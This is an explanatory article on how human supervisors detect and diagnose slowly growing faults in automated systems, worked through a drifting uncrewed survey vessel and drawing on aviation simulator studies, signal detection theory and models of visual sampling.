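# How people detect and diagnose gradual anomalies while supervising autonomous systems

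## The operator, the gradual anomaly and the questions to ask

In supervisory control, automation carries out a task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Airline pilots, power-station operators and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents all do this work. Part of their job is to notice what the automation misses. The hardest faults to notice are those that grow slowly or whose symptoms appear far from their cause, and the supervisor usually has other work to do at the same time.

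In this example, an operator on shore supervises four uncrewed survey vessels. The vessels steer themselves along planned lines and map the seabed with sonar. The operator reads the sonar data as it comes in and redraws the routes when necessary. On one vessel, the navigation computer's position estimate has begun to drift from the true position by 3 m a minute. The operator can compare the estimate with an independent position check, such as a charted wreck that appears in the sonar image. Each check has random noise with a standard deviation of 30 m, so roughly one check in three will be out by more than 30 m even on a vessel with no fault. An error of 300 m is dangerous because the routes pass that close to shoals. All these numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

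The vessel reaches the shoal 100 minutes after the first metre of drift. The autopilot steers by the same drifting position estimate that the operator's chart displays, so the chart shows the vessel exactly on its line throughout.

### What a supervisor does

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing staff. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe a supervisor who gives general directions to subordinates, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself, sensing, acting and correcting without waiting for the person, as it does on the survey vessels. The person works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning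 from the result. Sheridan and Hennessy also point out that the supervisor always sees and acts through the computer. This causes the survey operator's difficulty, since the chart on the screen comes from the estimate that has gone wrong.

Dividing the work by function shows more clearly which tasks compete with each other. Frank (2019), an overview in *Artificial Intelligence* of NASA's automation work for crewed spaceflight, splits mission operations into monitoring, planning, execution and fault management. Monitoring covers what state the spacecraft is in; planning covers what it is doing and when; execution covers which activity comes next and how the last one turned out; and fault management covers whether something is wrong, what it is and what follows from it. The survey operator does all four, monitoring by reading vessel status and sonar, planning by redrawing a route, executing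 by sending the route and confirming that the vessel has taken it, and managing faults by catching the drift. Arriving sonar data and routes that run out prompt the operator to do the first three, but nothing prompts a check of whether a vessel that looks healthy is at its reported position.

Large organisations divide these functions among many people. In mission control, Frank writes, one controller watches the power system and another watches the spacecraft's orientation, while separate teams plan the angle of the solar arrays and the crew's day. A small crew cannot do this, even before any cuts to support staff on the ground, so one person takes on several functions with help from software. NASA tried this arrangement for seven months on the International Space Station, where astronauts took on the planning, monitoring and fault management of a water-quality analyser with 22 data items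 to monitor and 70 possible faults. Crew and software together managed the analyser's activities with an 88% success rate. This is encouraging for the combination, but it does not separately measure how well the astronauts would have caught a slow fault that the software missed.

Uncrewed vehicles create the same pressure in a different way. Piloting a vehicle directly occupies one person. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US civil rules for small drones forbid one person to fly more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. Once the vehicles navigate for themselves, one person can oversee several, and the human role moves towards setting intent and constraints, authorising actions and handling exceptions. Four vessels is a plausible number. In the pilot study described in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015), each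 operator ran a simulated mission with either four or eight uncrewed vehicles. But one person now receives the exceptions from all of them, and Sheridan and Hennessy state that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once.

### Two kinds of anomaly

If an engine stops on one of the survey vessels, an alarm sounds, and the operator learns when and where the failure happened and often what caused it. Most people imagine something like this when they think of a person backing up a machine.

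A gradual anomaly is a departure from normal behaviour that grows slowly, with no single moment at which it becomes obvious. In the position drift, for example, the error after ten minutes is 30 m, no larger than the ordinary noise in a single check, and the eleventh minute looks much like the tenth. To see the problem, the operator needs to know both where the vessel is and how far out a healthy vessel's checks tend to be, and may lack either. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) makes the same distinction for supervisors in general, between knowledge of the system's present state and knowledge of the rules for acceptable behaviour.

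A causally complex anomaly is a fault whose visible effects appear far from its cause, or come from several causes at once. Suppose the operator's first clue is that neighbouring strips of sonar do not line up. The sonar may be working properly, because a compass bias, a fouled speed sensor or a bad satellite correction could produce the mismatch, alone or in combination. Frank observes that spacecraft faults often occur several at a time, and that the task is then to find the one root cause behind many symptoms. An anomaly can be both gradual and causally complex. The drift is gradual whatever causes it, and it is also causally complex if the operator has to trace it back from the sonar.

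Automation can make gradual anomalies harder to detect. When an automatic controller corrects for a developing fault, it keeps the readings steady and hides the trend until it can no longer compensate. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as a small part of a larger argument about the people who monitor automatic systems. She concluded that such systems should fail obviously.

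### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, where operators run continuous plant. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has given much thought to supporting them. On the survey vessels, the autopilot held a line in a cross-current, but the operator still had to decide whether the autopilot's position estimate was wrong.

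The operator still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder, because by then something is wrong with the process and ordinary actions may not be enough. Bainbridge concludes that an operator who is taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Meanwhile, operators no longer get practice on the job in controlling the process by hand. Their hand skills lose their timing, so an operator who steps in may make the plant oscillate and then be unable to tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction is the cause. Their knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, since people best retrieve what they use often. They build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also lacks a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the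 control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If a survey operator needed that long to get a feel for one vessel, it would drift 45 to 90 m in that time.

Having a person watch the system does not solve the problem. People attend poorly to a display on which little happens (the vigilance decrement), and they check a machine less than its real risk warrants once it has run well for a long time (automation complacency). Even an attentive person cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the owner installed it to decide faster and on more dimensions than a person can. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also suspected that the first generation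 of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge's argument draws on psychology and plant experience, and later evidence supports some steps better than others. Strauch, in a 2017 review also called *Ironies of Automation*, considers the issues still unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. The evidence on lost practice is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied the skills of pilots who use airline-style automation. According to Werfelman's summary of the results in *Use It or Lose It* (2015), instrument scanning and hand control held up well even in pilots who said they seldom practised, but some mental skills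 weakened, including keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge was therefore probably too pessimistic about manual skills and about right on mental ones. The drift requires the survey operator to know where a vehicle is without trusting the map, which is the kind of skill that weakened in the pilots.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians do worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before AI assistance came into routine use, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods without randomising patients, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the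 Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's reasoning to people overseeing AI agents, but describes its evidence as emerging.

None of this is an argument for returning the work to people. Bainbridge cites simulator work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better overall performance on a single control loop, but the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit. Supervising four vessels and reading their sonar is much closer to the complex cockpit.

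### Sensitivity, criterion and workload

When a position check comes back 45 m out, the operator has to decide whether the error is drift or noise. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a fault from normal variation, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a fault.

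Twenty minutes into the drift, the vessel's true error is 60 m. We count only error in the direction of the drift and assume that the noise follows a bell curve. The operator makes one check and reports a fault if the discrepancy exceeds a chosen threshold. The table gives the chance of each outcome for a strict threshold of 60 m and a lenient one of 30 m.

| True state | Operator reports a fault | Operator reports nothing |
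|---|---|---|
| Vessel 60 m off | Hit: 50% strict, 84% lenient | Miss: 50% strict, 16% lenient |
| Vessel on position | False alarm: 2% strict, 16% lenient | Correct silence: 98% strict, 84% lenient |

Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, and it does not change sensitivity. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average reading with a fault and the average reading without one, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the table it is 60/30 = 2 for both thresholds. Because the error grows by 3 m a minute, a single check made *t* minutes into the drift has d′ = 3*t*/30 = *t*/10. Waiting therefore makes the judgement easier, but an operator who waits until the fault is obvious will have let the vessel run onto the shoal.

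The right fix for missed faults depends on their cause. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, a miss can come from poor sensitivity or from a conservative criterion, and the criterion depends on the person's goals, expectations and beliefs about the consequences of a right or wrong report. A more precise position check improves sensitivity, but it does little for an operator who has learned that every false alarm means an angry call from the survey client.

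Workload, the total demand that current tasks place on a person's attention and time, determines whether the check happens at all. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected dozens and found none that was universally accepted. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Mental Versus Physical Workload* traces the disagreement to two starting points, one defining workload as the requirements of the task and the other as those requirements relative to the person's capacity. The first is useful to a planner, who can add up the demands of the tasks before knowing who will be on shift but must still ask whether that person can meet them. Demand also varies from moment to moment, as some of the definitions that Longo and colleagues reviewed make explicit, so a comfortable hourly average can hide ten minutes in which two vessels need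 new routes and nobody looks at the other two.

Monitoring should be counted as part of an operator's workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), which compares people supervising ground vehicles with people supervising aircraft, treats it as a task that uses mental resources of its own. Where awareness was worse on one platform, the study attributes the difference to higher demands and poorer understanding. Participants had no less attention available.

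### The chain to judge

The survey operator can prevent the harm only if the fault shows in something the operator can see. The operator then has to look at it, judge that it shows a fault and not noise, find enough of the cause to choose a safe response, and act before the error reaches 300 m.

The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities that each link holds, given that the earlier ones did. Five links at 90% give 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Four links at 99% and one at 20% give about 19%, and improving the four good links further would hardly change that. Because one weak link is enough for failure, a supervisor's presence alone gives little assurance that oversight works. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Green's survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight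 these policies ask of them, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

The links also share the same limited time, so the longer it takes anyone to look, the less time remains to find the cause. An operator who traces the drift to the right sensor in minute 105 has completed four links correctly, but five minutes too late.

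## Working out how the anomaly will show and how much time it leaves

A supervisor can catch a fault only if it shows in something they can observe. On the survey vessel, the drift shows only in the independent position checks. The drift rate of 3 m a minute, the 30 m of noise in each check and the 300 m danger limit are enough to work out how long the operator has.

### Computing the time margin

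Let *r* be the drift rate, σ the standard deviation of a single check and *D* the error at which harm occurs. Harm occurs *D*/*r*, or 100 minutes, after the drift begins. Suppose the operator waits until the error reaches 3σ, or 90 m, which is large enough to distinguish from ordinary scatter. That takes 3σ/*r*, or 30 minutes. Noise can push a single check past 90 m some minutes earlier, so 30 minutes is a slightly cautious estimate.

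Acting takes time too. If the operator needs five minutes to send a stop command and see the vessel obey it, they must start by minute 95. An operator who noticed the fault at minute 30 then has 65 minutes to find the cause and choose a response.

A slower drift gives this operator more time but doesn't improve the chance of noticing the error before it causes harm. At 0.3 m a minute, the error reaches 90 m, when the operator notices it, after 300 minutes, and 300 m, when harm occurs, after 1,000. The drift rate cancels out of the ratio of these times, so 30% of the time to harm always passes before the operator notices anything. The operator's chance depends instead on how large *D* is compared with σ. If the shoals lay only 80 m from the routes, the vessel would run aground before the error reached 90 m, however slowly it drifted.

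An operator who remembers every check can do better by combining them. Take an ideal observer who knows when a drift would have started and how steep it would be, and only has to decide whether it is there. A check made *t* minutes into the drift has an average error of *rt*, so its d′ (the size of the error in standard deviations) is *rt*/σ. When the noise in each check is independent of the others, the squares of these values add up. With *f* checks a minute over *T* minutes, the total is approximately:

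d′² = *f* *r*² *T*³ / (3σ²)

If the observer reports a fault when this total reaches a chosen value *K*, the time needed is:

*T* = (3*K*σ² / (*r*² *f*))^(1/3)

Setting *K* to 9 means a combined d′ of 3, the same strength of evidence as a single check gives for a drift of 3σ. With one check a minute, *T* is the cube root of 2,700, or about 14 minutes, when the vessel is 42 m off. At a tenth of the drift rate, *T* is the cube root of 270,000, or about 65 minutes, when the vessel is 19 m off. The time to harm grows tenfold but the time to detection grows less than fivefold, so the ideal observer detects the slower drift with a larger share of the time to harm remaining.

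The ideal observer's time is the earliest the operator could reasonably see the fault, so the vessel's time margin runs from minute 14 to minute 95, or 81 minutes. An operator who waits for 90 m loses 16 of those minutes.

The cube root also limits how much infrequent checks and noise delay the ideal observer. Checking every ten minutes instead of every minute raises the detection time to about 30 minutes, little more than double. With checks every minute, halving the noise cuts it to about nine minutes.

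The formula assumes independent noise, which a real system may not have. If the surveyors charted the wreck 20 m from its true position, every check against it would carry the same 20 m error, and combining the checks would not remove it. That is as large as the error at which the ideal observer detects the slow drift. A real operator also does not know when the drift began or how steep it is, so has to allow for many possibilities. Fourteen minutes is therefore an optimistic figure to design around.

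For a real system, a designer can estimate σ from records of normal operation and *D* from the layout of the hazard. The drift rate is usually unknown in advance, so the designer should repeat the calculation for the fastest and slowest plausible drifts, to check whether anyone could respond in time to the fastest and whether the operator's memory is long enough for the slowest.

### Forgetting, and accepting the drift as normal

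Operators usually judge a new check by whether it looks much like the recent ones, and few remember a list of past checks. Their sense of normal can be modelled as a running average in which older checks fade over about τ minutes. During a steady drift at rate *r*, this average rises with the error but lags it by *r*τ. At the faster drift rate, if τ is ten minutes, the gap between a new check and the average levels off at 30 m, which is no larger than the noise in a single check. At the slower rate, it levels off at 3 m.

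| | Drift of 3 m a minute | Drift of 0.3 m a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 300 m | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Ideal observer detects | 14 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Operator who waits for a 90 m error detects | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Operator who compares with the last ten minutes | Gap levels off at 30 m | Gap levels off at 3 m |

The operator's memory would have to cover the past 30 minutes for the fast drift, and the past five hours for the slow one, for the gap to reach 90 m. Slowness, which helped the ideal observer, makes detection harder for the operator. A written log of the checks, or a fixed reference value from before the voyage, would restore most of what the running average loses.

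Wickens and Kessel (1977) give a psychological account of the same process in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*. They argue that a person detects a failure by comparing information about the system's current state with an internal model of normal operation. Evidence builds up over time, but a person who spends long enough with the failed system starts to include its behaviour in that model. The chance of detection should therefore rise for a while and then fall. Their experiment could not test this theoretical prediction because each undetected failure ended after six seconds.

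### Gai and Curry's model of the human monitor

Gai and Curry at MIT turned this kind of reasoning into a model that predicts detection times. Their 1977 paper, *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, describes a pilot who watches the instruments while the autopilot lands the aircraft. The model has two stages, an estimator and a decision rule.

The estimator represents the pilot as predicting each reading from a simplified idea of how the displayed quantity behaves. It does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. Residuals scatter around zero while everything works, and a failure shifts their average.

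The decision rule uses a running sum of the residuals. In the doctoral thesis behind the model, *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, Gai (1975) first tried to base the decision on single residuals, but the residual when a subject pressed the button, after allowing for reaction time, had no special value. He concluded that people base their decisions on accumulated evidence, and he adapted a statistical procedure by Abraham Wald in which an observer keeps sampling until the evidence crosses one of two limits.

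Wald's procedure stops when the evidence favours "normal". A monitor has to carry on watching, so Gai followed an earlier proposal by Chien and reset the sum to zero whenever it fell below zero. Without the reset, a long healthy spell would build up a large negative sum that a later fault would have to cancel first. For failures in one direction, the rule is:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *e* − θ/2)

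Here *e* is the residual in standard deviations and θ is the size of shift the person is looking for. On a healthy system *e* averages zero, so subtracting θ/2 keeps bringing the sum back down. The person reports a failure when the sum passes a threshold, which depends on how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate. A second sum covers failures in the other direction.

In the model, divided attention adds noise to the readings, which gives a rough way to account for a busy operator in the time margin. If other work doubles the effective noise of the position checks, the ideal observer needs 22 minutes instead of 14, and the time needed to reach 3σ rises from 30 minutes to 60.

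An earlier version of the paper, also called *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing*, reduces the estimator to a high-pass filter, which lets quick changes through and weakens slow ones. The operator with the ten-minute memory is a simple filter of this kind. On the survey vessel, the residual for the fast drift levels off at one standard deviation. If the operator is looking for shifts of that size, θ/2 is 0.5, so the sum climbs by about 0.5 a check and passes a threshold of 5 after roughly 25 minutes. For the slow drift, the residual levels off at 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 subtracted at each check, so the operator will report the fault only by chance. Adding up evidence makes up for a short memory only if the drift is faster than a certain rate.

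Gai reports that the model's predictions fitted the landing experiments well, although only two pilots took part. The pilots found large instrument errors sooner than small ones, and found errors in the glide slope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its descent path, sooner than errors in airspeed. These results support the general form of the model but are not enough to set σ or the threshold for a different task.

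### Slow faults in flight simulators

In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) report two simulator studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration that used larger groups of pilots, 29 in the first and 24 in the second. The researchers told the pilots, who flew a simulated light aircraft, that they were studying routine autopilot use, and then introduced four failures during each flight.

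One failure in the second study closely resembles the survey vessel's. The attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly to a false right bank of 25 to 30 degrees, and the autopilot followed it and rolled the aircraft to the left. The pilots took 48.8 seconds on average to recognise the general problem, with a median of 34.8 seconds and a maximum of 263. In another failure, the motor that moves the ailerons ran to its stop, and the aircraft rolled at 12 to 15 degrees a second. The pilots first responded after 3.2 seconds on average, and none took more than 4.9 seconds.

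The difference between 48.8 and 3.2 seconds overstates the effect of slowness, because the first figure is the time to a diagnosis and the second is the time to a first reaction. Pilots facing the drifting indicator leveled the wings after 22 seconds on average, well before most of them knew what was wrong, though a faint horizon between the cloud layers helped them. A slow pitch failure of 0.2 degrees a second is a closer comparison, because Beringer and Harris recorded the first response to that too. It came after 16.6 seconds on average, about five times as long as for the runaway motor.

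The slow fault also took the aircraft further from level flight. The maximum bank averaged 48 degrees with the drifting indicator and 38 degrees with the runaway motor. The motor rolled the aircraft much faster, but pilots caught the roll early enough to keep the bank smaller.

Certification tests at the time allowed three seconds between the pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction in cruise and starting the recovery. With a slow fault, much of the danger can build up before the pilot recognises the fault and the three seconds begin. The tests could still catch this, because an autopilot failed the test if a malfunction put the aircraft in an unacceptable attitude before the pilot noticed. Test staff told Beringer and Harris about autopilots that had failed after malfunctions went unnoticed. The researchers also recommended longer delays in the tests for subtle failures.

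Some pilots lost more time after they had noticed something. In the first study, one failure rolled the aircraft at 1 degree a second. Pilots who responded by disconnecting the autopilot did so after 11.7 seconds on average, while those who first flew against it by hand took 37.5 seconds to disconnect it. Three pilots never diagnosed a slow pitch failure and kept flying by hand with the autopilot still engaged.

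They may have had ordinary reasons for this. Beringer and Harris mention that some organisations prefer pilots to work with the autopilot when a malfunction seems mild, and that an owner who watches the fault for longer can tell the repair technician more about it. A gradual anomaly looks mild at first, so it encourages this response. A survey operator might leave a vessel running to see whether the next check is better. That is reasonable at minute 20, but the operator should set a time to stop the vessel regardless.

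A fault that produces no movement can be harder to notice than a slow drift. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), 18 pilots each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. On some approaches, the autopilot stopped responding to its inputs in pitch or roll. On others, it stopped responding and also slowly moved the controls, so that the aircraft pitched or rolled at about a quarter of a degree a second. The experimenters counted a failure as missed if the pilot had not noticed it within 30 seconds.

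*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the MITRE Corporation, reports that pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures (18%) and 5 of 216 slow drifts (2%). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a dead failure and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. This is probably because a well-trimmed aircraft with a dead autopilot carries on much as before until wind disturbs it or the flight path requires a correction. A survey vessel whose steering died in calm water would also hold its line for a while, and the operator would see nothing wrong until the next turn.

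These counts are uncertain because Gawron's review matches some of Beringer and Harris's response times with the wrong failures and may contain other errors. The design of the 1968 experiment also suggests that each group of 216 approaches includes some with warning lights and some without. If so, pilots without a warning probably missed more than 18% of the dead failures. Vreuls and colleagues add that their pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach. Pilots on an ordinary flight don't expect a failure and would probably do worse.

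### When the automation hides the fault

In all these cases, the fault showed on an instrument, in the aircraft's motion, or in both. Masking, in which the automation compensates for the fault, can hide even these signs for a time.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, was cruising over the Pacific at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it compensated with the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, turning the control wheel further and further to the left while the captain attended to the engine and the falling airspeed. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, it could apply little more correction. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived to about 9,500 feet before the crew recovered control, and two people were seriously injured.

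The US National Transportation Safety Board, in its 1986 accident report, gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The falling airspeed and the turned wheel were visible, but the autopilot kept the aircraft's flight looking close to normal until very late.

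Beringer and Harris produced a similar sequence in their simulator. They made the pitch trim, which adjusts the aircraft's natural nose-up or nose-down tendency, run away towards nose-down. The autopilot pulled against the trim, hiding the change until the trim overpowered the autopilot. Of the 24 pilots, 13 dived past the speed limit or came so close to the ground that the experimenters stopped the simulation. The test was deliberately severe, because the simulated autopilot stayed engaged during the runaway, while the real model disconnects itself.

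*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on masking. In a moving simulator of a twin-propeller aircraft, 20 professional pilots each met a gradual build-up of ice once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. The ice made the elevator less effective, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered this by moving the control column forward. After 92 seconds the column reached its limit, and without corrective action the aircraft would stall. No display showed the ice or the position of the elevator.

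With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two in manual flight. The average detection time was 77.7 seconds with the autopilot and 69.8 seconds by hand, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. These averages understate the practical difference, because a pilot who notices the problem a few seconds before the stall can still prevent it.

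The other 12 pilots noticed the problem under autopilot because the column moved, and feeling it move seems to have helped. Of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column, two noticed the icing only at the stall, compared with six of the seven others. Those with their hands on the column detected the icing 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the difference may reflect how careful they were. Still, feeling the column move could plausibly help, which is a concern for aircraft whose controls do not move with the autopilot, as on some newer designs.

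The pilots could notice the fault without knowing what it was. They often attributed it to runaway trim, a jammed elevator or a shift of cargo or passengers, and only six named icing as a plausible cause. Each of those explanations fits a control column that keeps moving forward. Some pilots said a trim indicator would have helped them tell the possibilities apart.

An automatic controller that holds one quantity steady has to change another, and the fault shows in the second quantity. Suppose a survey vessel's steering gear is wearing, so that the autopilot needs another 0.2 degrees of rudder each minute to keep the vessel on its line. Waves also make the rudder angle vary, with a standard deviation of about 2 degrees, and the rudder can turn no further than 30 degrees. The added rudder angle reaches three standard deviations, or 6 degrees, after 30 minutes and the 30-degree limit after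 150. An operator who is watching the rudder and notices the change at 6 degrees has two hours before the autopilot can no longer keep the vessel on its line.

An operator who watches only the vessel's track sees no error for 150 minutes. The vessel then starts to slide sideways at 30 m a minute and reaches a shoal 300 m away in ten minutes. An operator who waits for a 90 m error uses up three of those minutes and has seven left to respond. Watching a quantity that shows the fault earlier would leave two hours.

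This does not solve the original position drift. The autopilot does not correct for that drift because its faulty position estimate places the vessel on its line. The rudder behaves normally, and only a measurement independent of that estimate can reveal the error. How an anomaly will show therefore depends on whether the automation can sense the fault. If it can, its corrections will contain the trend. Otherwise, the system needs an independent measurement, without which the time margin is zero.

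### Whether it helps to control by hand

Researchers in the 1970s disagreed about whether it is better to leave people at the controls if automation hides faults, and their experiments gave conflicting results.

The evidence for manual control came from tracking tasks. Wickens and Kessel had five students use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watch a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally, the way the cursor responded to control changed abruptly, and the students pressed a trigger when they noticed. They noticed faster when they were controlling the cursor themselves, but were slightly less accurate. In an earlier experiment by Young, people who were monitoring took two to five times as long to notice a change as people who were controlling.

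Wickens and Kessel had reasons to expect either result. People who control a system can compare their inputs with the system's response, which gives them a more exact idea of its normal behaviour. They can also feel their own hands working differently. But control takes up attention, and people may mask a fault, as an autopilot does, by adapting so smoothly that the error on the display disappears. They are then left with only the feeling in their hands, to which people tend to pay less attention than to what they see. The two pilots who noticed the icing late in manual flight seem to have masked it this way. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the pilots pushed forward or trimmed against the ice without being aware of it.

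It is less certain that feeling explains the advantage. Wickens and Kessel attributed their result to it, but Gawron describes a later test in which they removed the joystick's resistance. They expected detection to get worse, but it did not.

The opposing evidence came from a task much closer to real flying. In *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, Ephrath and Curry (1977) studied simulated landings in low visibility. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots took part, and the experimenters varied whether the pilot or the autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways and vertical movement. The pilots took longer to detect failures in a direction they were controlling by hand, and they missed only failures of this kind. Their workload was lowest when they monitored a fully automatic approach and highest when they were actively controlling the aircraft.

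Vreuls and colleagues similarly found that pilots were worse at detecting a further failure in the displays when they flew one axis by hand after an autopilot failure than when they monitored the full autopilot.

The experiments differed in the kind of failure as well as in workload. In the tracking tasks, the system began to respond differently to control, which the person controlling it is well placed to notice. In the landing studies, the aircraft departed from its intended path, which someone monitoring the instruments could see just as well. To reconcile the results, Rouse proposed in 1981, as quoted by Gawron, that controlling helps if it provides cues that directly reveal the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, it only takes attention away from detection.

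The 2025 experiment fits Rouse's account. Its pilots also faced an engine failure, in which one engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The loss showed on an engine pressure gauge and in the aircraft's motion. Pilots took almost the same time on average to detect it, 20.4 seconds with the autopilot and 20.8 seconds by hand, but they used different evidence. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 noticed the gauge first, while in manual flight 13 noticed the aircraft's tendency to roll and turn. Every pilot diagnosed the engine failure correctly. Flying by hand helped only with the ice, which had no display of its own, and the evidence for that benefit is borderline.

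Practising manual control may be useful even when controlling by hand on the job is not. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens repeated the tracking experiment with separate groups of students, some of whom learned only by controlling and others only by monitoring. The advantage of controlling was much larger than before, and controllers were now more accurate as well as faster. In a second round, students who had first practised controlling monitored better than students who had not. Practice at monitoring gave little benefit to students who then took control, and no reliable benefit to those who monitored again. This supports Bainbridge's view that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it, although the task was simple and the failures were sudden.

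Steering the survey vessel by hand would meet neither of Rouse's conditions. The vessel would respond normally to the controls, so the operator would feel nothing unusual and would steer by the same false position that had misled the autopilot. The operator would also have less attention for the other three vessels. Some hours of hand steering in training could still teach the operator how a vessel without faults moves in wind and current, which would help in judging a rudder angle that has begun to change gradually.

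## Estimating how often a busy operator will look

Operators can see the drift in the position checks only if they look at them. An operator who waits for a 90 m error can recognise the drift from minute 30. If they then need 20 minutes to find the cause and five to stop the vessel, they have to recognise it by minute 75. They therefore have 45 minutes to look at a position check at least once, while also reading sonar and redrawing routes for four vessels.

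### From the check interval to the chance of a look

The check interval is the average time between an operator's looks at a given indication. The simplest assumption is that looks come at random moments, so that a recent look makes another one neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one look in 45 minutes is then:

1 − exp(−45 / check interval)

| Check interval | Chance of at least one look |
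|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 20 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 60 minutes | 53% |

Noise in the checks hardly changes these figures. An operator who reports any error above 90 m will miss some drifts just after minute 30 and catch some just before it, and the two effects cancel out.

Regularity matters more. An operator who checked exactly every 45 minutes would be certain to look once in the window, whereas random checks would have to average 15 minutes apart to give a 95% chance of a look. Operators who fit their checks around other work may do worse than random. Suppose an operator checks every 12 minutes on average in the quiet half of a shift and every 60 minutes in the busy half. The average interval over the whole shift is 20 minutes, which suggests an 89% chance of a look during a drift. But the chance is 98% in the quiet half and 53% in the busy half,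 so the overall chance is about 75%.

### What draws the eye

In the 1960s, John Senders proposed that people look at each instrument about as often as needed to follow it. He based this on the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. If the fastest component of a signal repeats *W* times a second (its bandwidth), an observer has to sample the signal at least 2*W* times a second to reconstruct it.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes Senders's first test. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when any pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second. The students glanced at each dial 0.05 + 2.44*W* times per second, where *W* is the dial's bandwidth, which was close to what the theory predicted.

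In later experiments Senders used six dials, two of them very slow. The relationship was still almost perfectly linear but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*. By this formula, people looked at the slowest dial about every five seconds, though the theorem requires a look only every 17, and at the fastest about half as often as the theorem requires. Senders suspected that people had trouble remembering where the slow pointers were and so had less attention left for the fast ones.

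Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students again looked least often at the slowest dial, and they caught 31% of its limit crossings, compared with at least 47% on each of the other dials. A key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, so the task tested timing as well as noticing.

Sampling at the theorem's rate is enough to follow a signal but can be far too slow to catch a fault. If we treat the vessel's drift as the first quarter of a wave that peaks after 100 minutes, the whole wave takes 400 minutes. The theorem's rate is then one look every 200 minutes, but the vessel reaches the shoal in 100 minutes.

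The eye tracker also showed that the students did not look at the dials in a fixed rhythm. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast-moving pointers also drew their gaze. To notice a fast pointer before looking at it, they must have seen it from the corner of the eye. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested this with 33 students by hiding everything on the screen except a circle, slightly larger than one dial, that followed the student's gaze. The students then spread their looks almost evenly over fast and slow dials, and the share of crossings they caught fell from 47% to 31%.

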